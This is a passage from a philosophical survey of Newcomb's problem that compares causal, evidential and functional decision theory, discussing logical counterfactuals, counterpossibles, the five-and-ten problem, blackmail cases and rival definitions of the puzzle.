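The reply is much weaker if the predictor is 99% accurate and the world isn't deterministic, because both options are then compatible with the same past and the same money in the box. The one-boxer can still point out that nearly everyone who takes both boxes finds the opaque one empty. But a two-boxer already expects it to be empty and doesn't see how giving up the $1,000 in the other box would help.

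## Varying the output of the agent's computation

On Lewis's account the agent imagines a small miracle, and on Horgan's she imagines a different past. She could instead imagine that her reasoning reaches a different conclusion, and that anyone who has worked through the same reasoning reached it too. Yudkowsky and Soares built *functional decision theory* (FDT) on this idea. An agent who follows it takes one box in Newcomb's problem without believing that her choice sends a signal back to the predictor.

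### Two calculators

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7,336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too. Yudkowsky and Soares say both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. The calculators might also both happen to be pink, but their colors don't depend on a shared function in this way, so if one had been green, the other would still be pink.

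This approach treats the agent's way of deciding as a function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A good predictor has a model of her that computes the same function, or nearly the same one. So when she imagines the function returning a different act, she changes both her act and the predictor's forecast, along with everything that follows from either. She keeps the rest of the world fixed. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, the lesion doesn't compute anything, so she keeps it as it is and smokes.

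The formula adapts Pearl's method of intervening on a graph. Let *P* be the agent's probabilities, *G* her graph of what depends on what, *x* her observations and *V* the value of the outcome. E stands for expected value and "do" for an intervention. Under CDT she picks the act *a* that maximizes

E(*V* | do(*Act* = *a*), *Obs* = *x*).

Under FDT she picks the act *a* that maximizes

E(*V* | do(*F* = *a*)),

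where *F* is the variable in her model that stands for the output of FDT on the inputs *P*, *G* and *x*. So she sets the output of her function, not the movement of her hands. Her observations also enter differently, because they determine which output she sets.

For Newcomb's problem, the graph has two paths:

- output of the function → forecast → opaque box → payoff
- output of the function → choice → payoff

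The causal graph is the same as before, except that the function's output replaces the agent's state on Monday. The agent now intervenes on that output instead of on her choice, so her intervention affects the forecast as well as the choice. With a 99% predictor, the box is 99% likely to be full if the output is one-boxing and 1% likely if it is two-boxing, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. With a perfect predictor, these values become $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the forecast is correct in both imagined worlds.

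EDT gives the same figures, but an FDT agent doesn't get them by conditioning on her act. Even if she is quite sure that she will take one box, and so that the box is full, she can still work out what would happen if she took both. Her function would have returned two-boxing, and the box would probably be empty. She therefore has no reason to switch at the last moment for the extra $1,000.

A blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss shows the difference between the two theories more clearly. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites, so EDT recommends it. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and the tickle defence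 doesn't help EDT, because she would pay even if she knew all her own motives.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but they disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose she has termites and refuses. Under CDT, if she had paid, she would still have received the same letter, and the predictor would have been wrong. Under FDT, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter.

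FDT even allows the imagined world to contradict what the agent can see. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When she sees the million, she takes both boxes if she follows CDT or EDT. If she follows FDT, she takes only one, because if her function returned two-boxing in response to a full box, she would probably be looking at an empty one. Assuming she would take both on seeing an empty box, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. Vojta counted two scenarios as comparable if both fitted the agent's observations, and FDT's comparison doesn't meet even this permissive standard.

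### An impossible output

Suppose the agent's function is deterministic and returns one-boxing. It does so as a matter of mathematics, just as 6,288 and 1,048 make 7,336. The same function does not return two-boxing on the same inputs in any possible world, so a counterfactual that begins "if the function returned two-boxing on these inputs" has an impossible "if" clause. Philosophers call such a counterfactual a *counterpossible*. This one is also a *logical counterfactual*, because its impossible clause concerns what a computation returns.

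The imagined world satisfies match and needs no miracle in the agent's brain. If the predictor is perfect, it also contains no wrong forecasts. But under determinism, the state of her brain on Monday and the laws of nature together determine that she one-boxes. If she holds both fixed and imagines two-boxing, she has to suppose that the calculation leading from Monday's state to Tuesday's comes out differently, which is a mathematical inconsistency rather than a physical one like Lewis's.

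Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT has a similar problem, because imagining a different act while the forecast stays the same is like imagining a calculator that shows 3,159 while 6,288 + 1,048 still equals 7,336. Schwarz denies this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that includes much of his referee report on an earlier version of their paper. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines a person whose decision function returns one-boxing, and such a person could exist. This seems a fair defense of CDT, which never required the agent's function to stay the same.

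FDT can't easily use the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function. But the predictor studied the function she does use. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to suppose that everyone who predicted her function predicted it as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition. Schwarz asks why she couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, since such agents are possible. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for holding fixed that she follows FDT, but he can't find it in the paper.

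Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the twin prime conjecture being false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison helps only partly, because mathematicians don't know which of the two is impossible, while an agent who can read her own source code might be able to work out which act she won't choose.

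They also don't say how to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Their formula takes the graph *G* as given. Pearl has explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but they know of no such method for a graph of logical dependence, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

### Why every counterpossible comes out true

The possible-worlds account of counterfactuals is no help, because it makes every counterpossible true. Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren) shows in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that this result requires only weak assumptions. Suppose that the truth of "if A were the case, C would be the case" depends only on which A-worlds are C-worlds. If there are no A-worlds, it makes no difference what C is, so the sentences that begin "if A were the case" are either all true or all false. One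 of them, "if A were the case, A would be the case", is surely true, so they all are.

If an agent's function in fact returns one-boxing, it is then true that the box would have been empty if the function had returned two-boxing. It is also true that the box would have held a million dollars in that case and, as Schwarz adds, that it would have held a round square.

Most people feel that some counterpossibles are false. A standard example concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. It seems obviously false that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared.

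Williamson thinks this impression comes from a useful habit that sometimes misleads us. To judge a conditional, we suppose the "if" clause and see whether we would then accept the rest. Once we accept that the children wouldn't care, we reject the claim that they would. The habit works well when the "if" clause is possible, but we rarely check whether it is. He compares it with our reluctance to accept "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which logicians count as true because there are no dolphins in Oxford.

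His main positive evidence is proof by contradiction. Suppose that *p* were the largest prime. Multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 to *p* and adding 1 gives a number that no prime up to *p* divides. This number would be prime, since there would be no larger primes to divide it. But it would also not be prime, since it is larger than *p*. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and infer that there is no largest prime. If either conditional were false, the proof would have a false step.

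The usual alternative adds *impossible worlds*, in which impossible things are true. Williamson discusses a version by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, who treat an impossible world as a set of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them. Such a world could include the sentence that the agent's function returned two-boxing without including the sentence that the box contains a round square. Brogaard and Salerno count an impossible world as closer if fewer of its sentences conflict with the background facts. They break ties in favor of the world that preserves more of the implications a speaker could recognize by reasoning alone.

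Williamson objects that counting will not work when the sets are infinite, and that proofs by contradiction become unreliable because nobody who writes one checks which impossible worlds are closest. Impossible worlds raise a further problem for FDT, which requires that in the closest world where the function returns two-boxing, the forecast was also two-boxing. But a changed forecast is one more departure from the facts, so a simple count might favour leaving the forecast alone. FDT would then give the two-boxer's answer, unless somebody first decided that the forecast should change.

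### How a false sum spreads

An intervention on the agent's choice in a causal graph can affect only the variables downstream of that choice, because each variable has its own equation. A change to arithmetic can't be contained in this way. In an example of Williamson's, we suppose that 5 + 7 were 13. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 5 + 6 = 12, and eleven more subtractions give 0 = 1. Then if someone had given no right answers in a test, they would have given one. The false sum therefore has consequences for the test results, although no arrow connects them.

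We often fail to notice the spread because we stop deducing too soon. Asked whether 290 would be divisible by 3 if 289 were, most people say no, because the number after a multiple of 3 never is one. Williamson replies that a slightly longer deduction gives the opposite answer. For instance, 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would every whole number, including 290.

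An agent who supposes that her function returned two-boxing is in the same position. If she keeps the rules of arithmetic and the text of her own program, she can in principle derive that the function returned one-boxing, and from that contradiction she can derive anything. Schwarz points out that her probabilities also become incoherent, because she is certain of her supposition and presumably still certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-utility reasoning from more basic principles, applies to FDT, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

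Schwarz also asks whether supposing that FDT recommends a different act in this problem changes what it recommends in others. If it does, FDT might recommend an act here only because a different act would be better in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the general worry by saying that the agent doesn't need to evaluate every counterpossible, only to answer questions such as how this predictor's forecast would change if FDT returned another act. They add that people seem to answer such questions fairly well. Perhaps people do, but whoever programs an agent to answer them still has to specify which consequences it should follow and which it should ignore.

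### The five-and-ten problem

A program that works out the consequences of its own acts by ordinary logic can go badly wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties of reasoning about an agent that is part of the world it acts on, explain this with the *five-and-ten problem*. A program can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It has its own source code and a description of its surroundings, which simply pay out whichever note it takes. The program decides as follows:

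1. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

This looks safe, since the $10 plainly pays more. But if the search is long enough, the program takes the $5.

The trouble comes from the "if". In the logic that the program uses, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument then runs:

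- Suppose that S is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.
- It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
- Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this about itself, because it has its own code.
- Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
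- The program therefore proves S, and takes the $5.

So the program rejects the $10 because of a conditional that is true only because it rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. More computation doesn't correct the mistake, and because the program never takes the $10, it gets no evidence of what taking it would have paid.

In the post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a reader objects that the argument confuses the existence of a proof with the program's finding it. A program can miss a proof that exists if its search is too short or looks in the wrong places. Demski and Garrabrant avoid this problem by assuming that the search is long enough. They admit that their example is also lopsided, because a proof can only lead the program to take the $5. If the program instead looked for any proof about what each act pays and then took the better act, its choice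 would depend on the order of its search.

Yudkowsky and Soares's version of FDT avoids the problem because its agent reads the consequences off a graph instead of looking for proofs. But somebody has to supply the graph, and a program that had to discover for itself what depends on its output could not safely use ordinary "if" sentences to do it.

### Taylor's two alternatives

In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor proposes giving up logical counterfactuals and describes two ways to do without them. She argues that nobody has given a good account of them, and that in a sense nobody can, because reasoning about an incoherent world soon leads to a contradiction.

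According to *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. But before she decides, she doesn't know what she will do, and she believes it is up to her. She can therefore ask what result each act guarantees and choose the act with the best one. With a perfect predictor, she can work out that one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. She never has to suppose anything she knows to be false, so her beliefs stay consistent with the laws, the rules of the problem and mathematics. One of the two acts is in fact impossible, but she doesn't know which until she has decided.

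These conditionals are of the same kind as the program's in the five-and-ten problem, so spurious proofs are a danger here too. One precaution is the *chicken rule*, which requires an agent who proves that she will take one act to immediately take another. In the comments on the post, Taylor accepts that nonrealism probably needs a rule of this sort, and that such rules fail in some further puzzles.

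Her other proposal is *policy-dependent source code*. A robot whose code makes it take one box imagines taking both by imagining that it has different code. Every function still returns what it actually returns, so the imagined world is mathematically consistent. The predictor would have examined the different code and left the box empty, so match and filling hold as well. The imagined world does not share the real world's past, because the robot's programmers must have written different code. Taylor accepts that the differences run back through time until they reach different random events, initial conditions or laws. This is much the same as Leong's fully consistent world, with a program in place of a brain.

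The proposal also deals with spurious proofs. A program may prove that its actual code takes the $5. But it believes that its code would have been different if it had taken the $10, so the proof doesn't show how much it would have received in that case.

Demski objects that the imagined worlds could be too different from ours to be useful. Suppose a program has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always yielded 10 while right yields 5. A program that goes right despite this experience probably comes from a very different world, perhaps one where right usually yields 100. If the first program judges going right by what happens in that world, it will go right and get 5.

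Taylor answers that logical counterfactuals are stranger still, because they require us to imagine that a program designed to get the highest payoff correctly calculates that right is best, when left is obviously best. It is easier to imagine that the program has some other goal, or that it doesn't maximize anything. She concedes that the case resembles the smoking lesion, and expects her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT. Demski finds the idea more plausible after this exchange but still thinks his example would defeat it. His worry is essentially the causal decision theorist's complaint about comparability, since the program evaluates an option by how it turned out for a different, luckier program.

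Another commenter would delete the facts that conflict with the supposition before reasoning from it, and treats what to delete as a design choice. That may be good enough for an engineer with a particular task, but it can't settle Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to delete the forecast.

### Blackmail, and the son who follows FDT

Even if somebody solved the technical problems, Schwarz would reject FDT because of what it recommends. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin you and will stay quiet for $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but not perfect, and you will never be in this situation again. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive threats. Schwarz finds this insane because you have already received one, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its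 case from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this kind of consequence. In their version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, but makes the threat only when it expects payment. Suppose it wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. People who refuse lose $900 on average, and people who pay lose $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat and being certain that she is one of the blackmailer's mistakes. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

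Schwarz points out that, on this reasoning, refusing looks good mainly because of the worlds where no threat arrives, and the agent doesn't refuse anything in those worlds. So FDT can't be evaluating acts by what would happen if she refused. He recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and say only that she supposes that FDT recommends a certain act. He thinks those claims also conflict with ordinary English. If you can see that a box is empty and ask what you would get by taking it, the natural answer is an empty box. He allows that Horgan's backtracking reading becomes available when the predictor is reliable enough.

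One of Schwarz's readers passed on a reply by a commenter called dxu, who argues that the person holding the letter may be only the version of the agent that the blackmailer is considering, not the real agent. On dxu's view, if she refuses, she very probably is that version. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Dxu's argument would be more convincing if the predictor ran a simulation detailed enough to have experiences, but the blackmail case doesn't require one.

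Yudkowsky and Soares rely most heavily on the claim that FDT agents end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we count. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do better. Among people who see a million dollars in a transparent box, those who take both boxes do better, as they do among people who see an empty one. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets the threat or the million. A commenter argued that we should count this, since an FDT agent rarely faces the bad situations and, with a perfect predictor, never does. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he would test a theory by its results in a wide range of decisions, however the agents came to face them. Gallow's Erica and Chloe have the same disagreement. Schwarz adds that an agent could get some of the same benefits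 without FDT. For example, someone too proud to give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay under CDT, because she would rather be ruined.

His most troubling case involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have them. A follower of CDT would stay childless and be happier.

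A commenter objected that the story contradicts itself, because the father must have reasoned the same way about his own father, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz answered that he meant the connection to be only probable, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Under FDT, the son treats his own birth as depending on what he now decides just because his father ran the same function, even though the father made no forecast about him and offered him no reward.

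## What the statement of the problem holds fixed

One-boxers have a much shorter argument than those about miracles, pasts and computations. In the strictest version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor never errs, so anyone who imagines it making an error is no longer answering that problem. Leong used to argue this way. He thought the consistency conditions defined the problem, so nobody could drop one and still be solving it.

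### Dropping the conditions one at a time

The first question is whether the problem guarantees that the prediction matches the choice. If the predictor has always been right but could be wrong this time, all four outcomes in Nozick's table are possible, and philosophers still disagree about what to do. It would be odd to call this a different problem, because Nozick required only that the agent have great confidence in the predictor. Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is certain to be right, and he attributes the thought to a well-documented cognitive illusion. The usual calculations support him, since EDT and CDT each recommend the same choice at 99% accuracy as at 100%. But the definitional argument does not apply below 100%, because the problem then allows the predictor to be wrong.

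If we drop filling, the predictor is still perfect, but somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put the million in the box. The forecast no longer affects the money, so everyone should take both boxes, which has an expected value of $501,000 against $500,000 for one-boxing. The conflict can return if the person follows the forecast with probability *r* and tosses the coin otherwise. The box is then full with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 given one-boxing and (1 − *r*)/2 given two-boxing. The difference is *r*, so EDT favours one-boxing when *r* is above 0.001. Some link between the forecast and the money is therefore essential to Newcomb's problem, but two-boxers never proposed to drop it. In the world Lewis imagines, the box is empty because the predictor forecast two-boxing.

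Without lawfulness, the agent's choice could be exempt from the laws, so that nothing in her brain or her past settles it. A predictor who studies her brain would then lack the evidence to forecast her choice, and match would also fail, unless the predictor could see the future. If it could, her choice would in effect cause the forecast, and even CDT would recommend one-boxing. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, Gallow discusses a milder exemption that Reuben Stern proposes. Stern suggests that someone should regard herself as unpredictable to the extent that she is choosing rationally. Her choice then gives her no evidence about the forecast, and EDT joins CDT in recommending two-boxing. Stern concludes that the two theories really disagree about the nature of choice. Gallow accepts the calculation but rejects the conclusion, because CDT gives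 the same advice whether or not the agent is predictable.

### Rival definitions

The definitional argument also requires people to agree on the definition, and Gallow found that the contributors to the collection don't. His own version of the problem has no boxes. An evil genius has given you an envelope containing a cheque, and you can choose whether to pay her £1,000. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay and £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. She is right 60% of the time. Under EDT, paying is worth £599,400 and keeping the money is worth £400,600, while under CDT you are £1,000 better off keeping it. Gallow considers these changes to the problem superficial.

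Others are stricter. *Against Newcomb* lists the five conditions that Bermúdez uses, which for the two boxes come to this:

- Taking both boxes pays more than taking one, whether the opaque box is full or empty.
- Taking one box when it is full pays more than taking both when it is empty.
- The agent's choice has no causal effect on whether it is full.
- A full box is more likely given one-boxing, and an empty one given two-boxing.
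- EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing.

Joyce holds different things fixed. On his definition, someone who thinks she may be unpredictable, as Stern recommends, is not facing Newcomb's problem. Price and Yang Liu hold that in Newcomb's problem the agent should regard her choice as causing the forecast. EDT and CDT then agree, so what Price and Liu call Newcomb's problem doesn't count as one for Joyce or Bermúdez.

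Two-boxers can use the definitional argument too. Bermúdez's list includes the condition that the choice has no effect on the money, so a two-boxer could say that anyone who lets the money vary with the choice is discussing a different problem. One-boxers can reply with Leong's argument that the money can differ between imagined worlds without the choice causing the difference. But they are then arguing about counterfactuals again and can no longer rely on the definition.

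### The actual world or every world

People who agree that the predictor is perfect may still disagree about which worlds this covers. Leong compares several ways of stating the problem in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* (2019), where the predictor is called Omega. The statement "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega would be right whatever the agent chose, so people tend to apply it to every world the agent compares. If an infallible source instead tells the agent that "Omega will predict your choice correctly", this may cover only the choice she actually makes.

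The difference matters to an agent who is going to take both boxes. If Omega is right in every world, then in the world where she takes one box the forecast is one-boxing and she gets $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than she gets by taking both. If she knows only that Omega is right about her actual choice, she can imagine taking one box while the forecast stays the same. Omega is wrong in that world, but this contradicts nothing the source told her. There she gets nothing, which is $1,000 less than she gets by taking both.

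When Ahmed calls a predictor infallible, he means only that it is certain to be *actually* correct. A two-boxer can therefore accept that the predictor is infallible in this sense and still use Lewis's small miracle. The definitional argument requires a predictor that would also have been right if the agent had chosen differently. Dorst tried to establish something close to this by arguing that the predictor must be reliable across nearby worlds.

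Leong's other examples are less contentious. "The first box always contains $1,000" seems to cover every world, while the same sentence without "always" is ambiguous. The ambiguity doesn't matter, because nobody imagines a different sum in that box. If someone begins with "the game works as follows", listeners will probably apply what comes next to every option, since a decision problem is normally about winning a game whose rules don't change with the player's decision. This is a good reason to keep filling in every world, as both sides do. It helps less with match, because the predictor's accuracy could be a rule of the game or just a fact about the predictor's skill.

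His last pair concerns the money. "The box in front of you contains $1 million" could describe one world or all of them. Saying that the box contains either nothing or $1 million, and that in this case it contains $1 million, is clearer, because there would be no reason to mention an empty box unless the box is empty in some of the worlds the agent should consider.

One reader replied that the sentences in each pair mean the same thing, because there is only one world and what might have happened exists only in people's minds. Leong largely agreed about what exists, but thought people could still construct a meaningful notion of counterfactuals, though not a unique one.

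### A million dollars in plain sight

The distinction becomes important when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if the agent will take one box on seeing it. If the predictor is perfect and the agent sees the million, she will take one box, because taking both would mean the predictor was wrong. In the opaque version, either choice is consistent with the description of the problem, but here only one-boxing is consistent with it once she sees the million.

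The contradiction comes from combining two stipulations, that the predictor is perfect and that the box contains a million dollars. Both are true in the actual world, so she in fact takes one box and gets $1,000,000. What would have happened if she had taken both depends on which other worlds the stipulations cover:

| The predictor is perfect in | The million is there in | If she had taken both boxes |
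|---|---|---|
| Every world | Every world | No such world is possible |
| Every world | The actual world | She would have seen an empty box and got $1,000 |
| The actual world | Every world | She would have got $1,001,000, and the predictor would have been wrong |
| The actual world | The actual world | The description does not settle this |

One-boxers use the reading that gives $1,000, and two-boxers use the one that gives $1,001,000. Each side holds one stipulation fixed in every world and applies the other only to the actual world, so neither side can accuse its opponents of simply ignoring the problem's statement.

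The simplest way to remove the contradiction is to make the predictor fallible. In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Omega has been right in a couple of dozen games, or is right 99% but not 99.9% of the time. If someone sees the million and takes both boxes, Omega has made one of its rare mistakes. People still disagree about what she should do. In *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the 2018 collection, Spencer discusses Preston Greene's proposal to judge decision theories by their success. Greene points out that if we judge dispositions to choose by their success, we should take one box even when both are transparent. Spencer calls this a particularly vivid case of choosing an option that one knows for certain is the worst available.

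### Erasing what the agent knows

Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, kept the predictor perfect and proposed a method he called *erasure*. When only one choice is consistent with what the agent knows, she sets aside some of her knowledge until more than one is. For the transparent boxes, the method works like this:

1. She erases everything that implies what she will choose. This includes the sight of the million, because a perfect predictor puts it there only for people who will take one box.
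2. She lists the consistent worlds that fit what is left. In some she is a one-boxer, who sees the million and gets it. In the others she is a two-boxer, who sees an empty box and gets $1,000.
3. She compares the payoffs and takes one box.

In the second step, the predictor has to forecast what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, but no two-boxer ever sees one. Leong's solution is for the predictor to give a model of the agent the input "the box is full" and record its response. This is possible because a program can respond to an input it will never receive in reality.

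We can also erase too much. Suppose one-boxers are then offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers are offered a choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that she prefers more money to less, one-boxing no longer has a definite payoff, because some one-boxers will take the $1,000 and others the $2,000. Leong recommends comparing complete plans that cover all three decisions. The best plan that starts with one-boxing pays $1,002,000, and the best that starts with two-boxing pays $10,001,000, so she should take both boxes.

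Erasure gives a neat answer to the five-and-ten problem. The program erases the fact that it maximizes money and keeps only the fact that it takes the $5 with some probability *p*. Its expected gain is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 5*p*, which is greatest when *p* is 0, so it takes the $10 without needing to search for a proof.

Leong later gave up erasure as a foundation for counterfactuals. He had always found it shaky to make the agent forget a million dollars that she can see. On reflection, he thought he had weakened this fact rather than deleted it, changing "she sees a full box" to "she sees a full box, or the predictor is considering what she would do if she saw one". In his essay on social convention, he also argued more generally that erasure may be unnecessary if the problem statement makes clear which facts hold in every world. If it doesn't, the statement is ambiguous, and we have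 to decide how to read it before we know what to erase.

The decision about what to erase also determines the answer. If the agent erases the predictor's perfection instead of the sight of the million, both choices are possible again, but taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. Leong thought it more natural to erase what she sees, and came to believe that this was a matter of social convention, which no mathematical argument could establish.

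### Wolpert and Benford's two games

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) find a different ambiguity, about what the agent and the predictor can each control. Newcomb, who had worked with Benford, told him that he himself would take only the opaque box because there was no point in fighting a God-like being.

Let *y* be the agent's choice and *g* the predictor's forecast. There are two ways to break down the probability of each combination:

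P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*).

Both equations are ordinary probability theory. Wolpert and Benford propose that each side treats a different pair of factors as what the players set. Their one-boxer, "Fearful", thinks that the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), its accuracy for each choice, and that the agent sets P(*y*). With a perfect predictor, her best strategy is to take one box with certainty. Their two-boxer, "Realist", thinks that the predictor sets P(*g*) and the agent sets P(*y* | *g*). The agent can't see the forecast, so Realist makes P(*y* | *g*) the same for both forecasts. Two-boxing is then $1,000 better whatever P(*g*) is.

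To show that nobody can play both games at once, let α be the predictor's accuracy and *z* the probability that the agent takes both boxes. Under Fearful's assumptions, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Agent takes both | Agent takes one |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast was two-boxing | α*z* | (1 − α)(1 − *z*) |
| Forecast was one-boxing | (1 − α)*z* | α(1 − *z*) |

Realist requires the ratio of two-boxing to one-boxing to be the same in both rows. Unless *z* is 0 or 1, this means α² = (1 − α)², so α must be ½. If the predictor does better than a coin toss, then, an agent who might make either choice can't make it independently of the forecast. The proof does allow her to make one choice with certainty. Wolpert and Benford note that if *z* can only be 0 or 1 and the predictor is perfect, she should take one box.

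The algebra is correct, but some of the conclusions seem too strong. One is the claim that the predictor's accuracy is a red herring because the two games conflict at any accuracy above ½. But Fearful's best choice still depends on accuracy. At 50.03%, for example, she should take both boxes.

Wolpert and Benford also conclude that the question is "not properly posed", since it doesn't specify which game the agent is playing. A causal decision theorist can reply that she uses the two sets of assumptions for different purposes. She uses the predictor's accuracy to describe how people's choices in fact match the forecasts, and the independence of choice and forecast to describe what would happen if something set her choice from outside, as in Pearl's graphs. Their model has only two variables, so it leaves out the earlier state of the agent that causes both the choice and the forecast.

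Wolpert and Benford's equations don't include time either, so their analysis would be the same if the being acted after watching the agent choose. Fearful would then worry that the being can see her choice, while Realist would assume that she can hide it. Wolpert and Benford think this makes the disagreement clearer. Two-boxers are more likely to conclude that the model leaves out something important, since they would take one box if the being decided what to put in it after seeing their choice.

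Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, lets the agent be unsure about the order of moves. The probability she assigns to the move order measures her confidence in the being. If she values each dollar equally, she takes one box when this probability is above a threshold and both boxes when it is below. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that the description leads to a regress, which makes the problem ill-formed and therefore insoluble. Li and Zenker, in *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, judge that attempts to exclude the problem from the theory of rational choice have failed.

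### Whether there is still a decision to make

*Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* argues that one-boxers and two-boxers are wrong about when the agent decides, and that with a perfect predictor she only carries out her decision at the boxes. This is plausible for the transparent version if both stipulations cover every world, because she can tell from the million what she is going to do. In the opaque version she can't tell, so she still has to think about what to do, and her thinking is part of what the predictor foresaw. If determinism means that she is only carrying out a decision at the boxes, then someone ordering tea is only carrying one out too, and so was she at any earlier moment when she might have made the "real" decision.

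Bermúdez reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a perfect predictor. Spencer reports that, in Bermúdez's view, an ideal agent could never face a Newcomb problem. Bermúdez's reason is close to the tickle defence. Gallow explains that, in realistic cases, Bermúdez expects that the agent can collect all the readily available information about the forecast before she chooses, so EDT agrees with CDT and the last of his five conditions for a Newcomb problem fails. Gallow also points out that Bermúdez accepts that people face such choices and denies only that they are Newcomb problems. His argument therefore gives little help to someone who has to make one of these choices.

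### Convention and choice

By 2022 Leong no longer relied on the definitional argument. He reasoned that if the conditions hold in every imagined world just because people conventionally read the problem that way, then counterfactuals are a matter of social convention. A theory of that convention might describe how people speak, but it wouldn't tell anyone how to choose. He had noticed the difficulty in 2019, when he wrote that good decisions depend on counterfactuals and that what makes a decision good is surely not just a convention. He thought he could resolve it, but his only hint at how was a comment by Demski that probabilities are somewhere between subjective and objective. He later looked to evolution for an answer.

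His reasoning in 2022 is a little too quick. The rules of chess are conventions, but given those rules, some moves are better than others. Similarly, a convention could determine which problem someone has posed without determining its answer. Suppose a puzzle's author declares that the box would be full if the agent took one box and empty if she took both. It is then not a matter of convention that an agent who chooses by those counterfactuals should take one box.

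The comparison with chess fails for someone playing Newcomb's game. People in two countries might describe the game in the same words, but take "perfect" to mean that the predictor is right in every world in one country, and only in the actual world in the other. The same predictor visits both countries, examines the players in the same way and never makes a mistake. If the definitional argument were right, players in the first country ought to take one box for a reason that players in the second lack. But they all face the same predictor and the same boxes. A change in the rules of chess changes which positions win, whereas a different reading of "perfect" can't change how much money a player gets, except by influencing what she chooses.

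Leong therefore seems right that the wording of the problem doesn't determine what the chooser should do. Even if she knows how the predictor works and how often it has been right, and is certain that it is right about her, she still has to decide whether to compare her actual choice with an alternative in which the predictor is also right or one in which it is wrong. Whoever poses the puzzle can stipulate the answer, but a two-boxer will then want to know what makes the stipulated counterfactual true if her choice has no effect on what is in the box.

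## How natural selection could produce both intuitions

In July 2022, after giving up the definitional argument, Leong proposed studying the process that gave people the instincts behind the two demands. He believed this would help in finding the best way to fit the demands together. He mainly has natural selection in mind, though he doesn't rule out the influence of society.

This is a research programme, not yet a theory. Leong doesn't say what situations our ancestors faced or how either instinct helped them, and he doesn't derive an answer to Newcomb's problem. In replies to readers, he explains why he expects evolution to be informative. He thinks counterfactuals don't literally exist, so the stories people tell about what would have happened could seem arbitrary. But if the habit of telling them evolved, it probably reflects what worked for our ancestors.

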